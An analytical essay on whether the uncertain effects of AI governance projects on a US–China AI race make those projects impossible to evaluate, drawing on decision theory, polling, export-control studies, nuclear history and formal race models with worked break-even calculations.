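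Elliott Thornley accepts that credences may be imprecise but argues that some preferences are still justified (*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, as listed in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). Suppose two projects each have a direct benefit of 10 units. One also has a race effect of 100 units, which could be good or bad, and the other has the opposite effect. Neither project can be ranked against doing nothing. But tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 10 whichever way the race effects go, which is better than doing nothing.

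The same reasoning recovers the direct benefit without assuming that either race effect is zero, but only if the assessor can find a second project whose race effect is reliably the opposite of the first's. The result is also odd once the coin has landed, because she is left with a project she could not rank against doing nothing. The judge who discussed the essay admired it but doubted that people can identify which options the method rules out. He also thought that being best on just one acceptable probability distribution is very weak support for an option, since it may look terrible on others.

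Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that a preference can be more or less justified, so one dissenting probability estimate need not make two options incomparable. One of his formulas for the degree of justification divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Suppose the race effect would gain or lose 1,000 units, and an assessor can say only that p, the probability that it is good, is between 0.4 and 0.6. With a direct benefit of 5, backing the audit law has an expected value between minus 195 and plus 205, a range with a midpoint of 5 and a half-width of 200. Doing nothing is worth zero, so backing the law is better than doing nothing to a degree of 5/200, or 0.025.

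On this measure the direct benefit counts for something, but very little. If she lowers the bottom of her range for p from 0.4 to 0.39, the midpoint falls to minus 5 and the advice reverses. One of the judges similarly complained that the limits of anyone's range are too vague to give a definite verdict, even about degrees.

### Is there a sharp line between simple and complex cases?

Yim rejects Greaves's distinction, and Greaves herself has doubts about what it explains. Her three conditions also fit choosing a degree, taking a job, having children or giving up caffeine, as well as a government's decisions about war and taxes. All these choices have good arguments on both sides and no standard way to weigh them, yet most people make them without feeling clueless. She regards being paralysed by every such choice as something like an illness. She concludes that either the unease would-be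 donors feel is a similar mistake, or it really comes from something other than the three conditions.

Critics make the same point against the whole idea of complex cluelessness. In a 2019 comment on a forum post about Andreas Mogensen's paper "Maximal Cluelessness", Halstead argued that similar reasoning would apply to his own self-interest, and added that he still wouldn't wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. DiGiovanni attributes to Ngo the related objection that everyone lacks precise models and overlooks possibilities even in fairly simple decisions.

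DiGiovanni replies that there is a principled threshold. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse picture. Halstead's comparison passes because any sensible way of filling in the details favors looking before he crosses. The audit law with a direct benefit of 5 and race effects of 1,000 fails by this standard, because the recommendation reverses between credences of 49% and 51%. With a direct benefit of 300, the recommendation would stay the same throughout that range.

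*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a difficult question need not be hopeless. Someone who has reached no conclusion may still expect investigation to help. The claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation, however carefully they looked, is much stronger and should not be the starting assumption. This applies especially to race effects, because analysts can study how governments responded to earlier chip controls, whereas nobody can study which corridor meeting will produce a reckless official.

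The mirror test doesn't need a sharp line between symmetric and asymmetric effects, because the assessor only has to judge whether the imbalance could outweigh the direct benefit. Suppose she learns that one of the two deputies has a reputation for favouring crash programmes, so who attends is no longer perfectly symmetric. If a crash programme would do 1,000 units of harm and his attendance makes one more likely by 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.1 units, and she can ignore it beside a direct benefit of 5. If he makes one more likely by 1 in 100, the expected harm is 10 units and could reverse her decision. Even when each imbalance is small, she should add up those that point the same way.

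### Settling on a best estimate

Orthodox Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a precise credence in every proposition, think much of this discussion is unnecessary. On their view, each person settles on her own credences by whatever means and chooses the act with the highest expected value. Two people with the same evidence may disagree, but both can still decide, and neither has a rational reason to feel torn. Greaves sets out this position and allows that it may be correct.

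A good argument for this view, from Soares, is that everyone has to choose in the end, and that delaying or gathering more information is itself a choice. An assessor who refuses to put a number on the race effect still either backs the audit law or doesn't, and her decision shows how she weighed the effect. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give her a reason to pick either option.

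Lewis, whom DiGiovanni also quotes, notes that people forecast political events better than chance even when they understand those events poorly. Lewis thinks that guesses made in a similar way about which actions to prefer should be at least better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that it is unclear how much we can infer from this forecasting record about consequences on the largest scale, where no one has checked the guesses.

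The case for relying on forecasts is stronger for race effects than for the fate of the cosmos. Forecasters already answer questions like whether a government will raise its chip subsidies within two years of stricter enforcement, and others can score their answers. Claims about whether higher subsidies would make a catastrophe more likely are harder to check. An assessor could therefore trust a best estimate more for the early steps of a causal story than for the later ones.

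DiGiovanni's deeper objection is that any precise number would be arbitrary, because the evidence doesn't favour it over many others. A Bayesian can accept that her figure is shaky and still use it, as people do when they estimate how long a job will take. But her method doesn't justify entering zero, since her best estimate need not be exactly 50%, and in the audit law example a credence of 51% or 49% was enough to outweigh the direct benefit. DiGiovanni likewise concludes that anyone who rejects his second premise and trusts best guesses should look for the projects that do best after counting as many far-fetched considerations as possible, instead of ignoring those considerations.

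## Which way governance work pushes a race: mechanisms and evidence

All four example projects fail the mirror test, so an assessor needs evidence about the direction of their race effects. No race to build advanced AI has finished, and nobody can rerun one without the audit law for comparison. But researchers can study individual steps in the proposed mechanisms. They have asked voters how they would react to a rival's weapons, counted the patents of Chinese firms that lost American suppliers, and examined how governments behaved in the first years of the atomic bomb.

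Governance work can change a race through at least five mechanisms. The evidence about a mechanism gives a *direction* if it suggests that the mechanism pushes a race the same way in most circumstances, and a *conditional direction* if the way it pushes depends on something an assessor could find out about her project. Otherwise it gives no direction. Most of the studies measure speed or public support for speed. Hardly any measure carelessness, the other half of a race effect.

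### Describing AI as a contest with a rival

Officials who hear the threat briefing in example (b) may fund a faster programme and start to see safety rules as a handicap. The rival's officials hear about the speeches and the new funding, and respond in kind. A race can start this way even if nobody was racing when the first official spoke.

According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned as early as 2018 that talk of an AI race carries risks beyond those of an actual race. The paper adds that both the talk and the race make technical precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

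Polling supports the first step of the story, since many people's support for building something seems to depend on whether they think a rival is building it. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing them and 48% opposed it, but support rose to 53% if another country was thought to be working on them. The share who strongly supported it rose by 13 points to 25%. However, the question was about weapons, and people can change a poll answer more easily than a government can change a budget.

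The research centre GovAI tested arguments about the race in an experiment from around 2018, described in its *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some also read one of three short articles, assigned at random. The first quoted a national security official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

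The nationalist article made little difference. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. However, the comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows that more race talk adds little once people have heard some, but it didn't test the effect on people who had heard none. Nearly all American officials in 2026 must already have heard about a race with China, so one more briefing may change their views less than its critics fear.

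Many Americans already care whether the US leads in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said in June 2026 that being the leader in AI was important.

Some people who promote the idea of a race stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, telling him that America must win "the AI War". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. In their view, China is not obviously trying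 to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that us-versus-them framing wins government support at home and gives China a reason to join the race.

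The evidence about China is weaker than the evidence about American opinion. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public, and a state racing in secret would look much the same.

A mistaken belief that a rival was close or ahead helped drive at least two past weapons programmes, and both continued after officials learned the truth. During the Second World War, physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. The German project never came near a weapon, and American investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944. The Americans carried on even after Germany surrendered the following May, and tested their bomb in July. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was ahead, but it went on enlarging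 its missile force.

Historians remember these cases because the beliefs were wrong, so they don't show how often such beliefs are wrong. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 was real, and people who warn about a rival can fairly reply that a country needs to know when it has one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it use some of that time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the United States could get there without China starting a war to prevent it. He also assumed that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether AI systems would have the right goals.

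The evidence suggests that contest framing makes the race more dangerous. Believing in a rival raises support for building. The safer outcome that Aschenbrenner describes requires a later decision to slow down, and nobody has shown that contest framing makes that decision more likely. The size of the effect is much less clear from this evidence, and it could be small for a single project in a capital where officials already talk about the race every day.

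### Warning that AI is dangerous

Warning people that AI could kill millions also tells them that AI is powerful. One minister may conclude that nobody should build such AI, and another that her country should build it first.

Surveys have linked worry about AI to support for both regulating it and using it militarily. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people in seven countries who saw AI as a high risk were more in favour of regulating it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, though the researchers had expected them to be less supportive.

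Someone who fears what AI could do in an enemy's hands may, without contradiction, want both strict rules for companies and better drones for the army. But these correlations between attitudes don't show how a warning would affect someone who wasn't worried before.

In the GovAI experiment, the Musk and Hawking articles both warned that the race could end in a catastrophic war, but only the Musk article reduced support for military investment. The researchers estimated six effects, one for each of three articles on each of two policy statements, so one clear result is modest evidence. Still, it suggests that a warning about the race itself can make people want less of it.

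Before nuclear weapons existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. He pressed other physicists to keep fission research secret and alerted policymakers to the danger. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Szilárd's warning described both a dangerous technology and a rival who might get it. The US government acted on the warning about the rival and went on to build the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilárd's success was at best limited or ambiguous.

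Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that warnings can also lower safety standards. They say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race and of threats to human existence to justify rushing AI into military systems, which then face weaker tests than other critical equipment. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later formalised the analysis of nuclear risk. In the middle of the Cold War, he recommended that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. His example shows that a country in an arms race can still set limits. Khlaaf and Myers West don't measure whether military standards for AI would be higher without the warnings.

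Leaving officials uninformed about superintelligence has mixed effects too. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which may lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of it, but also makes them less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A warning that convinced them would remove both effects.

Even officials who fully understand the danger might still race. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare an AI race to the Cold War attitude of "better dead than Red". The three fear that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

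The evidence weakly suggests that a warning's effect on a race depends on what listeners come away fearing. It is more likely to ease the race if they fear the systems or the race itself, and more likely to feed it if they fear the country that might build the systems first. An assessor can find out which message a project means to send, but not which one its audience will remember. The briefing in example (b) is deliberately about a rival, so she should expect its audience to come away fearing that rival.

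### Restricting a rival's chips

A country that can't buy the best chips has to train its AI systems more slowly or on worse hardware. It can also pay its own companies to make replacements. If they succeed, foreign governments can no longer cut off its supply of chips.

In 2007, the United States restricted exports to China of many goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials drew up a list of 77 product categories, dropped 18 after a review and controlled the other 59. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had been importing the controlled goods with firms that had been importing only the dropped ones, before and after the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a boom in the Chinese economy.

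The rule did restrict trade. Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average, and their imports from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other countries didn't fill the gap. The same firms spent 49.1% more on research and development and filed 41.3% more patent applications. Their Chinese suppliers filed 361% more patent applications related to the controlled goods. Liu and colleagues found that the affected firms' response grew over the years.

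The share of affected firms filing any patent application rose by only 2.8 percentage points, so firms that would have filed some anyway must account for much of the increase in applications. Officials chose which products to drop partly by their military importance, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although Liu and colleagues got similar results with other methods. Patent applications also don't show whether a firm has a working product, and a firm that spends 50% more on research but still can't get the part it needs may be worse off than before.

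Studies of another American policy, the Entity List, suggest the opposite. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. It included a few Chinese firms in 1997, and the number rose sharply in 2018. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced the number and quality of their patents, and the entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched listed and unlisted firms from 2015 to 2022 and found that sanctions did not raise research spending. The question isn't settled, since other economists have found that listed firms increased their research spending and patenting.

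Knowledge also moves less freely after restrictions. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American applications for patents in China fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields relative to other fields. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because a shrinking American market gave them less reason to innovate.

The studies' findings conflict less than their headline results suggest. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patenting in the fields that supply the sanctioned ones, which fits the much larger rise among suppliers after 2007. Domestic suppliers gain customers when foreign sellers leave, while a firm that relied on American colleagues loses them and cannot quickly replace them.

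Evidence on chips themselves is less systematic, and three papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies interpret it differently. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls have mainly sped up China's use of its own equipment. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that the first rounds caused price rises and job losses in China, but also prompted an all-out government effort to become self-sufficient. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that this effort predates any serious controls on Chinese chipmaking. A state fund was already investing in Chinese equipment makers in 2015, and China has made its greatest progress in sectors that no controls covered.

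The last of these arguments makes the right comparison. Growth after a restriction doesn't show that the restriction caused it, because the industry might have grown faster without one. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without the controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. This is an informed guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened. But an analyst quoted by Electronics360 identifies a specific obstacle. Although Chinese firms have made progress in etching and cleaning equipment, lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon, still keeps China from making all its own high-end chips.

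China can also respond outside the chip industry. In China Pulse's survey *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026), Chinese respondents preferred to answer American chip sanctions by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic devices need, rather than by investing in domestic chipmaking. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports experiments in China in which American protectionism reduced support for trade, and parallel experiments in which it reduced support for cooperation on technology. Public opinion doesn't decide Chinese policy, but it can make retaliation easier.

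The project in example (a) would pay for more inspectors to enforce controls that already exist, so its assessor only has to judge the effect of stricter enforcement. Beijing has had a reason to build its own chip industry for years, and a few more seizures of smuggled chips may add little to it, which favours the project. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. Inspectors can't stop sales that the government has approved.

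The evidence indicates that restrictions slow Chinese progress where foreign equipment or expertise is hard to replace, but encourage domestic suppliers where it isn't. It doesn't show whether restrictions make the race more dangerous, because none of these researchers measured whether Chinese developers became less careful or whether American developers used the extra time to make their systems safer.

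### Making rules at home

Opponents of regulation argue that every month a company spends on compliance gives China time to catch up. If they are right, the audit law in example (d) would shrink the lead of domestic developers, who might then skip precautions the law doesn't require. An assessor would have to weigh that against the law's easing of competition between developers at home.

American politicians have acted on the first argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. The AI Now Institute, a research group, has found similar appeals to the race in debates about antitrust, data privacy and industrial policy. In September 2026 President Trump played down calls for an AI slowdown. Rendall and colleagues list his administration among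 critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground, and quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of which he disputes: that a lead gained through deregulation lasts, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that the country that moves faster ends up more secure.

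His evidence against lasting leads is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The figure predates the 2026 models, and test performance is an imperfect guide to strategic advantage. The narrowing gap also supports his opponents in one respect. Although a short lead is worth less, a given delay uses up a larger share of it. An audit that delays the leading developers by a month takes a twelfth of a one-year lead but half of a two-month lead.

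In discussing innovation, Abiri cites companies that say good governance frameworks streamline their work. He also cites research on environmental law, including a review that concluded such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That finding makes large effects from AI rules less likely but doesn't rule them out, because carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, while AI developers release new models every few months.

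Abiri's strongest argument is about security. Deregulated systems can help attackers produce propaganda or break into computers, and may later help them make biological weapons. These capabilities spread quickly, so the country that built the systems is exposed too. But most of this harm would occur however fast rivals were moving, so an assessor should count its prevention in the audit law's direct benefit, D, and not again as a race effect.

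Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, so a law that narrows the leader's advantage could increase the danger. In the same model, investing in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Audits could have this effect if passing one made a company overconfident.

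A domestic law could also worsen the race through politics, if voters who thought their country was falling behind demanded a crash programme. Polls give some reason to doubt this. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered American voters by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result, but that poll was commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for responsible AI use and so has a stake in the answer. In a March 2025 survey by Change Research, a majority also wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China down. Voters who say they would risk the lead might also change their minds if the country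 lost it.

The evidence doesn't show which way domestic rules push a race, because nobody has measured how an AI law changed the gap between two rivals or how carefully either of them worked afterwards. To estimate a particular law's effect, an assessor would need to know how long it would delay domestic developers, how far ahead they are, and whether the rival's developers face similar rules. Auditors in other industries may be able to help her estimate the delay, but the size of the lead changes from month to month.

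### Verification, transparency and talks

Supporters of verification research, example (c), hope that states will have less reason to race if they can check on each other. Critics fear that a dishonest state would use talks to gain time or inspections to learn its rival's secrets.

Transparency calms a state only if it was overestimating its rival. The satellite photographs of 1961 reassured the United States, but they would have alarmed it if they had shown several hundred Soviet missiles. Americans may once have overestimated China's AI. In the survey that included the arms race experiment, 45% rated China's AI research as above average and only 36% rated America's that way, though a study from the time put China's AI capability at about half of America's. GovAI warns that exaggerating China's strength could worsen tensions. If the gap has since closed as far as Abiri says, accurate information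 would reassure fewer people today.

The best-known attempt to stop a race by agreement is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for atomic weapons and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, while Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The plan didn't slow the race, and its failure probably did little to speed it up, because the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb.

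The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons did better. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like. Researchers working on verification could learn from the two cases that a country that is behind will see a method for confirming that everyone has frozen development today as a way of keeping it behind.

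The fear of giving away secrets has some basis. In Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, as Hatz describes it, engineers had to work together closely where the technology was complex, and each side risked exposing sensitive information. That kind of cooperation takes a lot of trust, which rivals in a race tend to lack. But secrecy protects less than governments hope. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and Toby Ord concludes that rival AI teams would also stay close behind. If a rival would learn most of the secrets anyway, letting inspectors in gives away less than it appears to.

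AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons in some ways. Rendall and colleagues note that inspectors can count planes and missiles but not AI, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which monitoring large data centres wouldn't detect. A verification method could therefore work for some years and then fail without either side noticing. Rendall and colleagues place more hope in joint safety research. It might succeed even if an agreement to limit development fails, because whoever builds superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it.

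The evidence suggests that verification and talks are more likely to ease a race when the terms don't preserve one side's lead, when each side can check the other without learning much else, and when the method of checking still works as the technology changes. That evidence consists of a handful of nuclear cases and scholars' interpretations of them. We can learn more from these cases about why agreements fail than about whether failed agreements do harm.

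Other policies can also change the result. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* describes experiments in which American protectionism made Chinese citizens less willing to cooperate on technology, so stricter chip enforcement could make a verification agreement harder to reach. A funder who backs both example (a) and example (c) can't work out their race effects separately and add them up, because the value of (c) may depend on how Beijing reacts to (a).

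## Why even odds do not make the expected effect zero

Even odds make the expected race effect zero only if the possible gain and loss are the same size, and a small difference between them can reverse the verdict on a project. Suppose the audit law has a direct benefit D of 1 unit and an even chance of improving the race by 20 units or worsening it by 24. Its expected race effect is

0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 24 = −2

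and its total expected value is 1 − 2 = −1. An assessor should therefore oppose the law. At even odds the total is D + (g − h)/2, so the law stops being worth backing once h exceeds g by twice the direct benefit. Here that takes 2 units, a tenth of g.

### The break-even probability

The assessor can also ask how likely a good race effect would have to be for the project to be worth backing. The total expected value is positive when

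D + p·g − (1 − p)·h > 0

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(g + h) > h − D, so the break-even probability is

p* = (h − D)/(g + h)

With g = h = 20 and D = 1, p* is 19/40, or 0.475. The project is therefore worth doing at even odds, but it would not be if the probability fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. If h is 24, p* rises to 23/44, about 0.52, and the project is no longer worth doing at even odds.

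When g and h are equal, the formula simplifies to p* = 0.5 − D/(2h), so p* depends only on the ratio of the direct benefit to the stakes.

| Direct benefit D | Stakes (g = h) | Break-even p* | Shift from even odds that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.4975 | 0.25 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0.475 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 20 | 0.40 | 10 points |
| 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 25 points |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 25 points |
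| 1 | 1 | 0 | no shift is enough |

An assessor can neglect the race effect when p* is below every value of p that she finds credible. If she can say only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the stakes are equal, the direct benefit D must be more than a fifth of the stakes. If D is larger than h, she can ignore p, because the project is worth backing even if it is certain to worsen the race. Training hospital inspectors to test diagnostic software probably meets this last condition, since no rival government is likely to care.

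A low chance of affecting the race also helps. If the audit law has only a 1 in 20 chance of changing the race, its stakes of 20 count as only 1 in expectation, and a direct benefit of 1 is enough to offset the worst case. But making a project smaller doesn't help if its direct benefit and race effect shrink in proportion. A pilot scheme with a tenth of each has the same break-even probability as the full programme.

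For projects that fail this test, the verdict depends on whether g and h are equal and p is one half. There are several reasons to doubt these assumptions, though none always counts against the project.

### Danger and the pace of the race

Suppose a project is equally likely to lengthen or shorten the most dangerous stage of AI development by a few months. If each month lost adds more danger than each month gained removes, danger rises more than proportionally as the race tightens. The harm from shortening the stage, h, is then greater than the benefit from lengthening it by the same amount, g.

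Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI companies during a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower takeoff therefore lets the companies reach each stage with more safety knowledge, although they also spend longer at each one. The first two columns below are Gan's results, and the third follows from them.

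| Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Added risk per month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 69 months | 6% | |
| 55 months | 12% | 0.4 points |
| 30 months | 47% | 1.4 points |
| 18 months | 75% | 2.3 points |
| 14.6 months | 81% | 1.8 points |

On these averages, if the takeoff would otherwise last 55 months, losing a month does about three times as much harm as gaining a month does good. A project with no direct benefit and an equal chance of gaining or losing a month would need a p of about 0.77 to be worth backing.

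The imbalance disappears in the fastest races. While the takeoff is longer than about 30 months, each month saved adds more risk than the one before, but by around 18 months each adds less, because a probability that is already 75% has little room to grow. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Gan's companies reach the 75% risk when they use half their computing power for capability research. If they used a quarter, the risk would be 66%, and if they used three-quarters, it would be 79%. A project with an even chance of causing either change would lower the risk by 9 points or raise it by 4, so it would be worth backing. Most of that difference arises because the lower share lengthens the takeoff by about four months, while the higher share shortens it by only about two. An assessor who claims that danger rises more than proportionally therefore has to say which quantity her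 project would raise or lower by equal amounts, such as the length of the takeoff or the share of computing power.

Gan presents the figures as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model holds spending on safety fixed and leaves out foreign rivals. The model also depends on safety research making progress. If the companies learned nothing about safety, a slower takeoff would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and speeding up would reduce the risk.

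Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the opposite assumption about how danger grows in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms whose capabilities can exceed a steadily rising level of safety. The danger may jump as soon as capabilities pass that level, but each further step adds no more danger than the one before. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but raises the risk of doom on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other.

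The size of the lead may matter more than the pace. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. "Enmity" in the model runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to that team as a disaster. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to 100%. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 removes the risk. Stricter chip enforcement, example (a), could therefore reduce the danger if it widened the lead, even without slowing the leader.

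A project that reveals how far ahead each side is can also raise or lower the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was lowest when no team knew anyone's capabilities, including its own. But according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover that they are close cut corners. An assessor of the verification research in example (c) therefore can't estimate g and h without a view on how large a gap the inspectors would find.

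### How rivals answer escalation and restraint

International relations scholars call it a *security dilemma* when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues warn that the prospect of one country gaining a decisive advantage through superintelligence could create an intense one.

The dilemma gives rivals a reason to copy escalation more readily than restraint. A government that ignores a rival's new AI programme may fall permanently behind, while one that ignores a rival's pause keeps its position, though it may miss a chance to slow down safely. A pause is also easier to fake than a new data centre, so a cautious government may wait for proof before pausing too.

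Suppose the audit law is equally likely to make domestic developers 10 units more dangerous or 10 units safer, and a foreign rival copies 80% of any escalation but only 40% of any restraint. The total harm in the bad case is 18 units, and the total gain in the good case is 14. At even odds, the expected race effect is therefore minus 2, which outweighs the law's direct benefit of 1. To break even, the law would need a 17/32 chance, or about 0.53, of making domestic developers safer.

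Rivals might copy restraint only weakly. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule binding all three companies would reduce it to 6%. Gan doesn't report how the rivals would respond to an equally large acceleration, so these results aren't evidence that rivals respond more strongly to escalation. In the baseline case, the rivals don't respond at all to very small changes in either direction. If the commercial prize were smaller relative to the value a company keeps without winning it, they would speed up when one company slowed slightly.

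People in a laboratory version of a race seem to copy restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people acted as competing companies, with 338 participants in the analysis. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize, but unsafe choices increased a winner's chance of losing everything.

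The rival's previous move was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice. Among players who were tied with their rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. Players were also more likely to switch to a safe choice when the rival had just made one. Falling behind made unsafe choices more common, which suggests that restraint by one side can calm the other by removing its fear of losing.

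The experiment can't show whether escalation is more contagious than restraint. Each rival had only two moves, so the researchers could compare responses to the two but had no neutral move to measure either against. They also hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and participants risked only their payment for the task, not anyone else's safety.

Fudenberg and Koh identify conditions under which profit-seeking firms would restrain each other without an agreement. They consider two basic strategies, racing and mutual restraint. If the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk either strategy is stable, and at high risk only restraint is. Under the restrained strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader eventually pauses, and firms that are level pause together unless they are already too far beyond what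 is safe. Neither firm wants to break away, because the other would follow and both would face the danger.

This works less well if firms can keep new capabilities secret until release, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival notices and so has more to gain by cheating. An assessor has most reason to expect unequal responses where the rival thinks the danger is small or can't see what its competitor is doing. Where both sides fear the technology and can watch each other, she has much less reason to set h above g on these grounds.

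### Irreversible losses

The permanence of extinction does not by itself make a bad race effect larger than a good one. If a project is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the two possible effects are the same size no matter how bad extinction would be, because the same permanent loss is at stake in both.

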